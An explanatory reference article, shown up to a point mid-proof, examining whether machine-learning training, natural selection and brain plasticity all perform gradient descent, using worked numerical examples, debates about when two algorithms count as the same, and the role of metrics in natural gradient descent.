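# Do machine learning, evolution and the human brain run the same gradient-descent computation?

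## The claim and the three processes it joins

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that neural network training, evolution by natural selection and learning in the human brain all run the same computation, gradient descent, in different physical systems. Neural network training uses gradient descent because engineers program it to. Nobody designed evolution or the brain, and biologists described both in their own terms long before anyone compared them with machine learning. Whether they also run gradient descent is therefore an empirical question.

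### One step of gradient descent

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by multiplying and adding. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training means finding good values for them. The engineer defines "good" by choosing a loss function, which measures how badly the network does with a given set of weights.

Consider a network with one input x, one hidden neuron with the value h = w₁x, and one output y = w₂h. (Real networks also apply a nonlinear function at each neuron, which is left out here to keep the arithmetic short.) Suppose the input is 2, the correct output is 5, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3. The hidden value is then 1 and the output is 3. If the loss is the squared error, it is (3 − 5)² = 4.

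The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. One can estimate a slope by changing one weight slightly and measuring how the loss changes. Raising w₁ by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.024, so the slope for w₁ is about −24. Raising w₂ by 0.001 instead lowers the loss by about 0.004, so the slope for w₂ is about −4. This method needs a separate trial for every weight, which is impractical for a network with billions of them.

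Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass from the output. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. Since the output is w₂ times h, the slope for w₂ is −4 × 1 = −4, and the slope for the hidden value h is −4 × 3 = −12. Since h is w₁ times x, the slope for w₁ is −12 × 2 = −24. The −12 is the error passed back to the hidden neuron. Its size depends on w₂, a weight later in the network, and much of the doubt about whether a brain could do the same comes from this dependence.

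Gradient descent now changes each weight a little in the direction opposite to its slope. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.74 and w₂ from 3 to 3.04. The output becomes about 4.50 and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.25. With a step size of 0.1, the weights would have jumped to 2.9 and 3.4, the output to 19.72 and the loss to about 217. The steps have to be small because the slopes describe the loss only near the current weights.

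A training set has more than one example, so suppose we add a second, with input 1 and right answer 1. At the starting weights the network outputs 1.5, which is slightly too high. The slopes are +3 for w₁ and +0.5 for w₂, so this example alone would lower both weights, while the first would raise them. The gradient over both examples is the average, −10.5 and −1.75. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead computes each step from a small random sample of the data. Single steps can go the wrong way, but they are right on average and take far less computation.

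Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with refinements of this procedure. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a text. The weights ordinarily stay fixed after training ends. A model can still get better at a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

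### Selection and plasticity

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differential reproduction: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. Biologists call an individual's expected reproductive success its fitness. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish carry a variant that leaves 1.1 descendants per generation on average, while the other half leave 1.0. After one generation the variant's share is 0.55 out of 1.05, about 52.4 percent, and it keeps rising. The make-up of the population changes even though no single bacterium improves. Mutation produces new variants regardless of whether they would help, and differences in reproduction sort them afterwards. On its face, this process doesn't resemble the backward sweep in the network. Credit assignment means working out how much each weight or gene contributed to a result, and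 in evolution it happens only through which individuals survive and reproduce.

The brain's counterpart of a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another. Most neuroscientists think that lasting changes in these strengths, called synaptic plasticity, are the main physical basis of learning and memory. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse grows stronger when the neuron before it repeatedly helps make the neuron after it fire. In the usual formula for this rule, the change in strength is proportional to the product of the two neurons' activities. With a constant of 0.01, the formula raises w₁ by 0.02 and w₂ by 0.03 in the small network.

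Both weights move in the same direction as under gradient descent, but only by coincidence. If the right answer had been 1 instead of 5, every slope would have changed sign and gradient descent would have lowered both weights. Hebb's rule would still have raised them, because it uses neither the right answer nor the loss. So a brain that changes its synapses in small steps may or may not be following a gradient, even if those steps improve its performance.

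Theorists have since proposed many rules that, like Hebb's, use only what is available at the synapse. According to Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, all of them have performed worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. Their performance as engineering doesn't establish which of them, if any, the human cortex uses.

### How much the claim asserts

People who call these processes the same can mean very different things. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI, contains the mildest version of the claim. CuriousApe11 asked why people so often compare the two, and a user named faul_sname answered that evolution "looks kinda like gradient descent if you squint". In the design of minds, faul_sname suggested, evolution would be gradient descent on the hyperparameters, the settings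 an engineer fixes before training. Cultural evolution would be gradient descent on the process that generates the training data, and learning would be gradient descent on sensory input. The gradients at these levels would point in different but somewhat related directions.

The same user thought the way the bacterium *E. coli* finds food was a better biological match for gradient descent. When its flagella turn one way, they bundle together and the cell swims roughly straight. When they turn the other way, they push in all directions and the cell tumbles at random. The cell swims more and tumbles less in good surroundings, so it drifts toward the food without ever determining which direction is steepest.

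This version of the claim is hard to deny, but it asserts little. In the two-weight network, raising w₂ from 3 to 3.04 while leaving w₁ alone would lower the loss from 4 to 3.84. Enough small local steps like this would bring the loss to zero, even though they ignore half the gradient. Many kinds of tinkering fit the same description. If evolution and the brain share only this much with machine learning, knowing how one of them works gives little help in predicting where another will end up.

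A stronger version of the claim is that the gradient underlies all learning. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, comes closest to stating this publicly in its account of a paper on plasticity. According to the paper, gradient computation may be "extremely easy and common in nature", because it arises almost inevitably from circuits in which two signals together govern how a synapse changes, and brains have such circuits for other reasons. Four phenomena that neuroscientists usually treat separately would then come from the same underlying dynamics: Hebb's strengthening, the opposite effect in which joint activity weakens a synapse, changes at one synapse caused by activity at others, and changes in how readily synapses change. If this is right, the contrast between Hebb's rule and the gradient in the example above is less informative about real brains than it seems, since the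 Hebbian behaviour would be one aspect of a process that does descend a gradient.

As the word "may" indicates, that is still only an argument that brains could compute gradients easily. Evolution also has a different role here than in the three-way claim. In the paper, gradient-like learning arises through simple evolutionary dynamics that compute no explicit gradient, so evolution would have produced a gradient learner without being one itself. More abstract support for the strong version comes from a theorem showing that a wide class of learning rules can be rewritten as steepest descent under a suitable measure of distance.

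The most specific version of the claim is about the weights. It appears in a long comment under Zack Davis's *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026), a LessWrong post about the document the AI company Anthropic uses to try to shape the character of its model Claude. The commenter dictated it on a phone and had Claude lightly clean up the transcript. The comment was written by 22 March 2026, when the blog post *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* reprinted its opening.

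Davis had written, in an earlier post, that a serious plan for making AI safe would rest on a detailed understanding of how every part of the brain works. The commenter replied that there is no cleaner mechanism waiting for anyone to find it. As far as a compact description of such systems exists, it is "gradient search over an architecture that implements a predictive objective", and everything else is an enormous library of particular habits and facts. People had pointed to fast human learning as evidence of something better, and the comment offers an account of how a slow learner could look fast:

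1. During the day, experience sits in something like a language model's context window, the stretch of input that the model can take into account at once. The commenter guesses that the brain's holds one to three days of experience, or some millions of tokens, and calls this a napkin estimate.
2. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory, sorts this material. Some of it gets a tag as important and the rest fades.
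3. During sleep the hippocampus sends the selected memories to the cortex, the same one over and over, and the cortex slowly changes its synapses.

The commenter's main evidence is the repetition. The commenter argues that if the cortex needs a memory repeated many times, each change must be small. Learning this way in real time would be unbearably slow, so the brain puts it off until night. The commenter concludes that "there is no trick for fast learning" and that the slow updates in GPT (OpenAI's line of language models) and in people are the same. On this account, if a player can't get a video game's button sequences right but plays them fluently after a night's sleep, the player has had a weight update overnight.

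Part of this has good support. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Replaying the past, predicting the future* (2025) reports that studies over the past twenty years have shown that memory consolidation and learning occur during sleep, and that researchers have observed replay, the phenomenon the comment builds on, in many species. But two kinds of update can both be slow and repeated without being the same. Hebb's rule with a small constant is also slow and would also need many repetitions. The updates would be the same if they moved each synapse in the same direction, and their timing doesn't show whether they do. The commenter also asserts, without citing a source, that the hippocampus learns by predicting the next token, as GPT does.

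A reply to the comment made a different objection, that people keep updating their weights every day of their lives, whereas developers update a model's weights for some months and then stop. This is a fair point about how companies run their models, but it has no bearing on whether the updates follow the same rule.

The commenter does not include evolution among the processes that run the same computation. He or she describes programs that imitate evolution, by mutating candidates at random and keeping the better ones, as a failed approach. Without a gradient, the commenter says, there is no way to find the part of a program that needs changing, and the search space is far too large.

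### Buckman's rival pairing

Jacob Buckman, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that gradient descent corresponds to evolution rather than to human learning. He starts from four differences between how a person learns and how a network trains. A network finishes training before it is used, while people have no separate training phase. A model reads several orders of magnitude more text than a person of comparable fluency. People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but training a network further takes a large dataset. And a network that trains on something new may abruptly lose an old skill, whereas human skills fade but don't disappear in this way.

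Buckman argues that the many researchers who read this list as a sign that neural networks are deficient, or as a list of things to fix, are comparing the wrong things. Gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and in-context learning corresponds to what people do when they learn. Evolution took billions of years to compress the experience of countless ancestors into DNA, much as pretraining compresses a vast body of text into weights, and both are slow and use a lot of resources. A person then improves quickly from a stream of experience, as a pretrained model does from a stream of tokens. On this view, a child who recognises dogs after seeing two of them should be compared with a pretrained model that has two examples in its input.

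These considerations are mostly about the role each process plays in producing something intelligent, and two processes could play the same role but work differently. Buckman discusses how they work in only one sentence of his main text, where he calls gradient descent and evolution two examples of locally greedy optimization, meaning that each takes whatever small step improves on its current state. In a footnote, he claims that, given "a handful of assumptions" he does not list, the expected change in any trait under evolution follows the gradient of fitness, and backpropagation is a vastly more efficient way to calculate the same update. This claim is much stronger than anything in the main text, and it can be checked mathematically.

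Buckman concedes that the pairing is weak in places, since large language models have more parameters than human DNA could hold and start a session far more capable than a newborn. In a reply to a LessWrong post, *a learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, a reader makes the same point much more strongly. The reader estimates that about 99.9 percent of what people know, in the sense of their synaptic strengths, comes from their own lives, because a genome of at most some hundreds of megabytes could never contain it. Pretraining would then be a poor match for evolution, which contributes something closer to a network's architecture than to its weights. The 99.9 percent is a guess, but the genome is small enough that the objection holds even if the figure is well off. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also answered CuriousApe11, similarly thinks that evolution mostly designed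 a learning algorithm, which then runs within each lifetime.

None of these writers claims that all three processes are strictly identical. The mild version covers all three loosely, the comment under Davis's post joins brains to language models, and Buckman's footnote joins evolution to gradient descent. Combining the comment and the footnote would give the full claim, but each author rejects the other's half.

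AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The question came up there because some writers predict how training will shape an AI's goals from how evolution or upbringing shaped human goals. Others, including Quintin Pope in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, dispute the inference. Part of the dispute is over how alike the processes are.

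## What it takes for two processes to run the same computation

Two computer programs can sort a list into the same order through different steps. Suppose both receive the list 4, 2, 3, 1. One uses insertion sort, the method many people use to arrange a hand of cards. It takes the numbers one at a time and moves each leftward past any larger ones, so the list becomes 2, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 1, then 1, 2, 3, 4. The other uses mergesort. It sorts the pairs 4, 2 and 3, 1 separately, which gives 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers in front, which also gives 1, 2, 3, 4.

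Given the same list, insertion sort and mergesort return the same sorted list, but they take different steps. Insertion sort makes six comparisons in this example and mergesort makes five. On a thousand numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and mergesort fewer than 10,000.

The physical mechanism can vary independently of the steps. The same laptop chip can run two programs that take different steps. A person sorting numbered index cards by hand can take the same steps as a mergesort program, without any electronics.

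The strict claim is that evolution, brains and network training follow the same steps. Reaching the same result is not enough, since a person and a pocket calculator can both multiply 17 by 24 without anyone concluding that they do it the same way. Nobody who equates the three processes means that they share a mechanism, because DNA, synapses and computer chips are different things.

### Marr's levels of analysis

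The usual terms for these distinctions come from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. His computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system solves it, including how it represents the inputs and outputs. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, illustrates the levels with sorting. Bubble sort, mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms for the same problem. The same algorithm can be implemented in Python on a MacBook, in C++ on a PC, or by a person with index cards.

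Marr's terms can mislead here because two systems match at his computational level if they solve the same problem, even by different methods. People who say that the brain and a neural network run "the same computation" usually mean the stronger claim that the two match at the algorithmic level.

The number of levels is not settled either. Marr counted four in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with an extra level at which an algorithm becomes tied to particular mechanisms. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) also argues for four. Its extra level is the computational architecture, meaning the processors and memory and how they are organized. Engineers could build the same architecture from vacuum tubes, relays or integrated circuits. The paper adds that the levels constrain one another. An algorithm that needs to send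 errors backward is therefore a candidate for the brain only if the brain's wiring can carry them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks make the distinction between algorithm and implementation less clear.

Researchers can disagree for years because they compare systems at different levels without noticing. Several groups trained networks on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and disagreed about whether the networks all learn the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to mixing up levels of abstraction. The networks' internal circuits differed, but the paper reports one abstract solution that fits them all. It calls this solution a universal abstract algorithm, even though it places the match at Marr's computational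 level.

Gradient descent raises the same problem. One program could find the small network's slopes by changing each weight in turn and another by backpropagation, and both would then update the weights in the same way. They would appear to run the same algorithm if we recorded only the weights after each step, but not if we also recorded how each program found the slopes, and Marr's levels don't determine how much detail to record.

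### Why "the same algorithm" has no agreed definition

People usually think of an algorithm as more abstract than a program, so two programs in different languages can express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition of exactly when two programs do this. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no such definition exists.

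One of their examples is the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. Euclid's version keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. From 12 and 30 it goes to 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The usual version today divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 30 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is again 6. For 1 and 1,000, Euclid's version needs 999 subtractions, while the modern one needs a single division. A child who can subtract but not divide could follow only Euclid's version. Most mathematicians still call both the Euclidean algorithm.

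Whether two processes run the same computation can also depend on the machine. A Turing machine is a very simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. If it writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the version of Euclid's algorithm that divides and the version that subtracts become the same program.

Blass and colleagues think that whether two algorithms count as the same depends more on one's purpose than on differences of opinion. Suppose one program needs another's output. It can run the other program once and store everything, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. Or it can rerun the other program whenever it needs another character of the output, which saves memory but takes much longer. An engineer with a strict limit on time or memory would treat these as different algorithms, but the difference hardly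 matters to one with plenty of both. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method from numbers to polynomials cares about the underlying idea, that each remainder is smaller than the divisor, and not about time or memory.

A series of small changes can also turn one algorithm into another. To alphabetize exam papers, Blass deals them into stacks of three to six, sorts each stack by insertion, and merges the stacks in pairs. Slightly larger stacks would hardly make it a new algorithm. But if he kept enlarging them until there was only one stack, he would be doing pure insertion sort, and if he shrank them to one paper each, he would be doing pure mergesort, which is a different algorithm. So even if an argument connects evolution to backpropagation through a series of procedures, each barely different from the last, the two may still be different algorithms.

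Theorists have offered narrower definitions. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) treats two algorithms as equivalent if they have the same states and behave the same way in every situation. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm are different by this standard, because one takes several steps where the other takes one. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) compares the step-by-step records that programs produce when they run, so it counts two differently written programs as one algorithm if both simply return a true-or-false value unchanged. Blass and colleagues had remarked that there was no natural measure of distance between programs. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as theirs, proposes such a measure, which would make sameness a matter of degree.

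Without an agreed definition of "the same algorithm", anyone who claims that two processes run the same one should also say which differences they are ignoring and why those differences don't matter for the purpose at hand. Buckman did part of this when he wrote that backpropagation calculates the same update as evolution but far more efficiently. He is ignoring the difference in efficiency, which an engineer choosing how to train a network couldn't do, because efficiency determines whether the training ever finishes. Someone asking what sort of goals a process tends to produce could perhaps ignore it, if the updates really are the same.

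### The argument that a rock can run any program

Some philosophers have raised a more radical doubt. If it is easy enough to describe a physical object as running a program, then "the brain runs gradient descent" would be true but would tell us nothing. Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1988, and Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out in detail before replying to it. In outline, it goes as follows:

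1. A computation consists of a set of states and a rule for which state follows which.
2. An object runs the computation if one can pair the object's physical states with the computation's states so that they occur in the right order.
3. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it.
4. A rock therefore passes through seven different stretches of physical states between 12:00 and 12:07, one for each minute.
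5. Take a computation that alternates between states A and B. Give the label A to whatever states the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and the label B to the rest.
6. The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. By the second premise, it runs the computation.
7. The argument used nothing special about rocks or about this computation. So every ordinary object runs every computation that takes no input.

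The same trick works for training a network. When the small network trains on its first example, its weights go from (0.5, 3) to about (0.74, 3.04), then (0.80, 3.05), then (0.81, 3.06), while the loss falls from 4 to less than 0.001. If we pair these four settings with the rock's states at 12:00, 12:01, 12:02 and 12:03, the rock has done three steps of gradient descent.

Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He argued that, on the standard definition, an object is a digital computer if its states can count as 0s and 1s. Nothing in physics makes a state a 0 or a 1, so an observer has to assign the symbols. This is why writers could imagine computers made of water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats, mice and cheese. But an observer can assign symbols to anything. Searle concluded that, by this definition, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor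 of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle granted that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the conclusion about the wall. But he thought his deeper point would survive, that people assign computations to physical things and never discover them there. If he was right, people could not discover by experiment that the brain runs gradient descent, the way they discovered that the heart pumps blood.

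### Why the rock doesn't run it

Chalmers rejects the second premise because it covers only what actually happened. He argues that to run a computation, an object must also be disposed to go through the right states in other circumstances. He doesn't rely on the complaint of some earlier critics that Putnam's groupings of states are unnatural, because he sees no objective way to separate natural groupings from unnatural ones.

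The rock fails this test in two ways. First, its transitions are not reliable. If a cloud had passed at 12:03, the rock would have been in a different physical state, and nothing guarantees that this state would have the right label. Second, a program usually has states that a particular run never reaches. Putnam's labels cover only the states that occurred, so they don't specify what the rock would do in the others. In Chalmers's terms, Putnam has matched only one trace of the computation, which is the sequence of states in a single run.

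Chalmers then shows that his own reply is not yet strong enough. Suppose an object contains a clock (any part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states) and a dial (any part that stays in whichever position someone leaves it). The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the spare dial positions supply physical states to pair with the program states that this run didn't reach. With suitable labels, the object would satisfy all the "would have" statements for any program that takes no input. Chalmers answers that such programs are too simple to describe a mind, because without input each state always leads to the same next state.

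Adding inputs to the definition of a computation excludes most objects, but not enough of them. Imagine one machine that outputs zero whatever it receives, and another that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless. If the simple machine also had a dial and a memory of its past inputs, one could label its states so that it counted as running the prime-number test. To prevent this, Chalmers requires the computation's state to have several components, each paired with a separate region of the object, and requires the regions to affect one another as the program specifies. Such a labelling then becomes physically impossible in practice, because every region would have to store the full history of all the others. In a system with three components, each region would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps.

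He doesn't claim this settles the matter. The requirement still allows those impossibly large cheats, and it may exclude some real computers because they move the contents of their memory around as space becomes free.

Another objection is that the labels can't be invented after the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* attributes this view to Jack Copeland, who holds that a real computational description fixes its labels first and must then keep fitting whatever the object does. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, makes a related point with whole numbers. One can pair step 1 of any program with the number 1, step 2 with the number 2, and so on, but all the information about the program comes from the pairing, which is only a list of the program's steps.

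The encyclopedia also describes a test by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini that doesn't depend on what a system would have done in other circumstances. It requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as its label does. For example, if a rock warms in the morning sun and someone labels its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock fails the test. Its actual temperature shows whether a 0 is the first or the second, which the label alone doesn't show.

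Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened and defends a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, that over a limited time every open physical system reproduces the trace of a program's run. Bishop and Chalmers are arguing about minds, where the dispute is hard to settle because it isn't obvious why events that never happen should affect what someone experiences now. The question is easier for learning, because people want to know whether the brain follows a gradient largely so that they can predict what it would do with different experiences, and they can't predict that from a record of one run.

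This also answers much of Searle's deeper worry. Chalmers agrees that an observer can choose among several true descriptions of one object, since most objects run many simple computations at once. But the observer doesn't determine whether a description is true, including what it implies about other circumstances. So a claim that a brain follows a gradient can be wrong, and experiments can test it.

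### Five requirements

The following test applies these points to gradient descent. It is this reference's own summary, and other writers might divide the matter differently.

1. Variables: there is a stated set of quantities that change, such as the weights of a network, the strengths of synapses or the shares of genetic variants in a population.
2. Objective: the changes lower or raise one number, and one can name that number without first looking at the changes.
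3. Direction: the changes follow the gradient of that number, at least on average, under a metric fixed in advance. (A metric is a rule for how far apart two settings of the variables are, and it decides which direction counts as steepest.)
4. Route: both processes get their information about the gradient by the same procedure.
5. Response to change: if the objective changes, the updates change to match.

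The requirement about variables comes from Chalmers's demand for separate parts. It stops anyone from changing what a "weight" is halfway through the comparison.

Copeland's objection is why the objective must be named beforehand. A leaf that blows across a yard and stops against a fence has reduced its distance from that spot on the fence. Every process that ends somewhere lowers some number like this, so a number chosen afterwards is no evidence that two processes run the same computation. The metric must also be named beforehand, because almost any improving change can count as the steepest if the metric can be chosen freely.

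The requirement about route is based on work by Blass and colleagues. Two processes can make identical updates but arrive at them differently, and whether this difference matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Keeping route separate from direction means that anyone who claims two processes run the same computation has to decide whether the difference matters.

The last requirement adapts Chalmers's reply to learning. The rock that "trained" the small network shows why it is needed. If the training example had had a different right answer, gradient descent would have changed the weights differently, but the rock would have done the same thing. Hebb's rule also fails this requirement, because it doesn't use the right answer.

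### A ball and a thermostat

A ball on a hillside looks like a clear natural example of gradient descent, and people often use it to explain the idea. The variables are the ball's two horizontal coordinates, and the objective is its height, which we can specify before releasing the ball. The ball also takes a different path if someone reshapes the hill.

It doesn't quite meet the requirement about direction. The slope determines how the ball's velocity changes, and the ball keeps the velocity it already has. A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls through the bottom and climbs the other side, where its height increases and it is moving against the direction of gradient descent. In thick honey this wouldn't happen. Friction would use up the marble's speed almost at once, and it would creep down the steepest slope and stop at the bottom. (Engineers often train networks with a term called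 momentum, which makes the weights behave somewhat more like the marble without honey.)

The marble in honey therefore performs gradient descent, although it learns nothing. Gravity and the push of the bowl where it sits set its direction. Nothing in the bowl corresponds to a backward pass through the layers of a network, so the marble fails the requirement about route when compared with backpropagation.

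If a marble in honey qualifies, finding gradient descent somewhere in nature is not remarkable by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who accept that every physical object performs some computation are likely to reply that an object's behaviour is explained by the particular computation it performs, not by the fact that it computes. Similarly, the informative part of a claim about the brain is which variables change, which objective they improve and how the brain finds the direction in which to change them.

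A thermostat is a harder case. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and switches a heater fully on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. The variable is the heater's setting, on or off. A reasonable objective is the squared difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees, and the number on the dial fixes that objective in advance.

With only one variable, the requirement about direction is easy to meet. The heater can only go up or down, so any change that helps is in the steepest direction. With a billion variables, only a tiny fraction of the changes that help are close to the steepest direction. Even with one variable, the thermostat matches gradient descent in the direction of its response but not in the size. At 18 degrees, the slope of the squared difference with respect to temperature is 2 × (18 − 20) = −4, and at 19.9 degrees it is −0.2. A process that followed the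 gradient would respond twenty times more strongly at 18 degrees, but the thermostat runs the heater at full power at both temperatures.

A thermostat responds correctly when its target temperature changes. If someone turns the dial down to 16 degrees, the heater goes off. But suppose an electrician mistakenly connects the thermostat to an air conditioner. Switching the machine on now cools the room, so the slope of the objective with respect to the machine's setting has reversed. A process that followed the gradient would reverse its response too, but the thermostat would keep switching the machine on in a cold room, making the room colder. Its only information about the slope was the installer's assumption that "on" means "warmer".

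So the thermostat usually moves the temperature closer to its target, but it isn't doing gradient descent. The wrongly wired thermostat also suggests a test for brains and populations. A system that improves under normal conditions may be following the slope, or it may have a fixed response that happens to suit those conditions. To tell which, an experimenter has to change how the variables affect the objective and see whether the updates change too.

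### What each version of the claim needs

Two processes can be called analogous if each has variables and an objective, and there is some reason to think that small changes to the variables tend to improve the objective. The changes don't have to follow the gradient. The thermostat meets this standard, and so does a program that adjusts only one weight of a network. The forum user who thought that evolution looks like gradient descent "if you squint" was claiming roughly this degree of similarity.

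A claim that both processes belong to the class of gradient descent also has to meet the requirements about direction and response to change, but the processes can take different routes. The marble in honey belongs to this class, and Buckman's footnote includes evolution in it. Knowing that a process belongs to the class is useful because mathematical results about gradient descent then apply to it. For example, if the steps are small enough and free of noise, the objective never gets worse, and the process stops only where the slope is zero.

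Two computations are strictly identical only if they meet all five requirements, including the same route. The commenter under Davis's post seems to mean something close to this about GPT and people, but the evidence from sleep doesn't establish the direction of the brain's updates or the route.

Even strict identity doesn't require the two processes to have the same variables or objective. Blass and colleagues ask whether mergesort is one algorithm or a different one for every kind of thing it sorts, and most programmers would say it is one. Likewise, a company can use the same algorithm to train one network to play chess and another to predict text, and the networks will end up doing very different things. Anyone who wants to predict an AI system's goals from human goals therefore has to show that the algorithm is the same and also that the objectives, and the systems whose variables change,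 are alike in the ways that shape goals.

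## When a change counts as gradient descent

The steepest direction of a loss function depends on how one measures the distance between two settings of its variables. This is why the requirement about direction includes a metric fixed in advance.

The small two-weight network shows the problem. On its first example (input 2, right answer 5) the slopes are −24 and −4, so a step size of 0.01 raises w₁ by 0.24 and w₂ by 0.04. Suppose an engineer records w₁ in tenths, as 5 instead of 0.5. The network is the same, but adding a tenth changes the loss only a tenth as much as adding a whole unit, so the slope for w₁ is now −2.4. With the same step size, w₁ rises by 0.024 tenths, or 0.0024 in the old units. That is a hundredth of its previous change, while the change in w₂ stays the same.

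A computer program applies gradient descent to the numbers it stores, so the programmer's choice of units determines which changes count as gradient descent. A synapse has no stored number, so a biologist could describe its strength by the voltage it causes, the number of receptors it has or the amount of transmitter it releases. Gradient descent on each would predict different learning.

### A bell curve described in two ways

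Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, compare following a gradient to climbing a mountain by always walking at right angles to the contour lines on a map. If the map is skewed sideways, the mountaineer will take a different route up the same mountain.

Their main example is fitting a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its two variables are the mean μ, which is the center of the curve, and the width. The width can be written as the standard deviation σ or the variance σ², and each determines the other.

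Let the target curve have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, as in their example, and let the fitted curve start with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. Here it equals

((μ − 4)² + 4) / (2σ²) + ln(σ/2) − 1/2

and starts at about 2.81. Gradient descent on the mean and the standard deviation moves them at relative speeds of 2 and 7. Gradient descent on the mean and the variance moves those at 2 and 3.5. But when σ is 1, a small rise in the variance raises σ by only half as much, so σ itself now moves at a speed of 1.75. The middle of the curve shifts as fast as before and the curve widens four times more slowly.

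In general, the two versions differ by a factor of 4σ², which is a hundredfold at a standard deviation of 5. Both improve the fit, but with a step size of 0.01 the loss falls to about 2.33 using the standard deviation and to about 2.65 using the variance. Statisticians also use the precision, 1/σ², which gives a third path.

A metric removes the ambiguity by defining the length of a change. For two variables, it is a 2 × 2 matrix M that gives a small change (a, b) the squared length M₁₁a² + 2M₁₂ab + M₂₂b². Ordinary distance gives a² + b². M must be positive definite, meaning that every nonzero change has a positive length. The steepest direction is the one that lowers the loss most for a small step of a given length. If y is the negative gradient (the list of slopes with their signs reversed), that direction is M⁻¹y, where M⁻¹ is the inverse of M.

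In the bell-curve example, using ordinary distance on the variance is the same as multiplying every squared change in σ by 4σ². Once this metric is stated, steepest descent follows the same path whether the width is written as σ or as the variance. Steepest descent under such a metric is called *natural gradient descent*. According to *Decoupling Learning Rules from Representations* (2017), the statistician Shun-ichi Amari argued that if the variables of a loss have a geometry of their own, gradient descent should use M⁻¹y in place of y. Some writers reserve the name for one particular metric, discussed below, but here it covers all of them.

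Surace and colleagues complain that neuroscientists often derive a learning rule by choosing a loss and taking its slopes, without noticing that they have used ordinary distance on whichever variables they chose. A loss gives a family of rules, one for each metric, or way of measuring distance. In 2007 a theorist derived a rule for how neurons adjust their own excitability, and in 2013 others derived a different rule from the same loss under a different metric. The family is very large, because by Surace and colleagues' count, specifying a metric for n variables takes n(n + 1)/2 separate functions, or 500,500 for a thousand synapses.

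### The theorem that every improvement is steepest descent

Steepest descent under any metric lowers the loss if the steps are small enough. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2026) proved the converse in *Effective Learning Rules as Natural Gradient Descent*. For any loss that has a gradient, a change that lowers the loss is steepest descent under some metric.

Let g be the update, the list of changes to the variables. A very small update lowers the loss in proportion to y·g, the sum one gets by multiplying each entry of y by the matching entry of g. So the update is an improvement when y·g is positive. In that case, the theorem states, there is a positive-definite matrix M for which Mg = y. This is the same as g = M⁻¹y, the formula for steepest descent. The proof consists of writing the matrix down:

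M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + Σuᵢuᵢᵀ

Here yyᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is yᵢ times yⱼ. The vectors uᵢ can be any set that spans all the directions perpendicular to g. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Multiplying g by yyᵀ/(y·g) gives y times (y·g)/(y·g), which is y.
2. Multiplying g by any uᵢuᵢᵀ gives zero, because uᵢ is perpendicular to g. So Mg = y.
3. The squared length of a change x under M is (x·y)²/(y·g) plus the sum of all the (x·uᵢ)². None of these terms is negative. For all of them to be zero, x would have to be perpendicular to every uᵢ, which makes it a multiple of g, and also perpendicular to y. Since y·g is positive, only x = 0 satisfies both.

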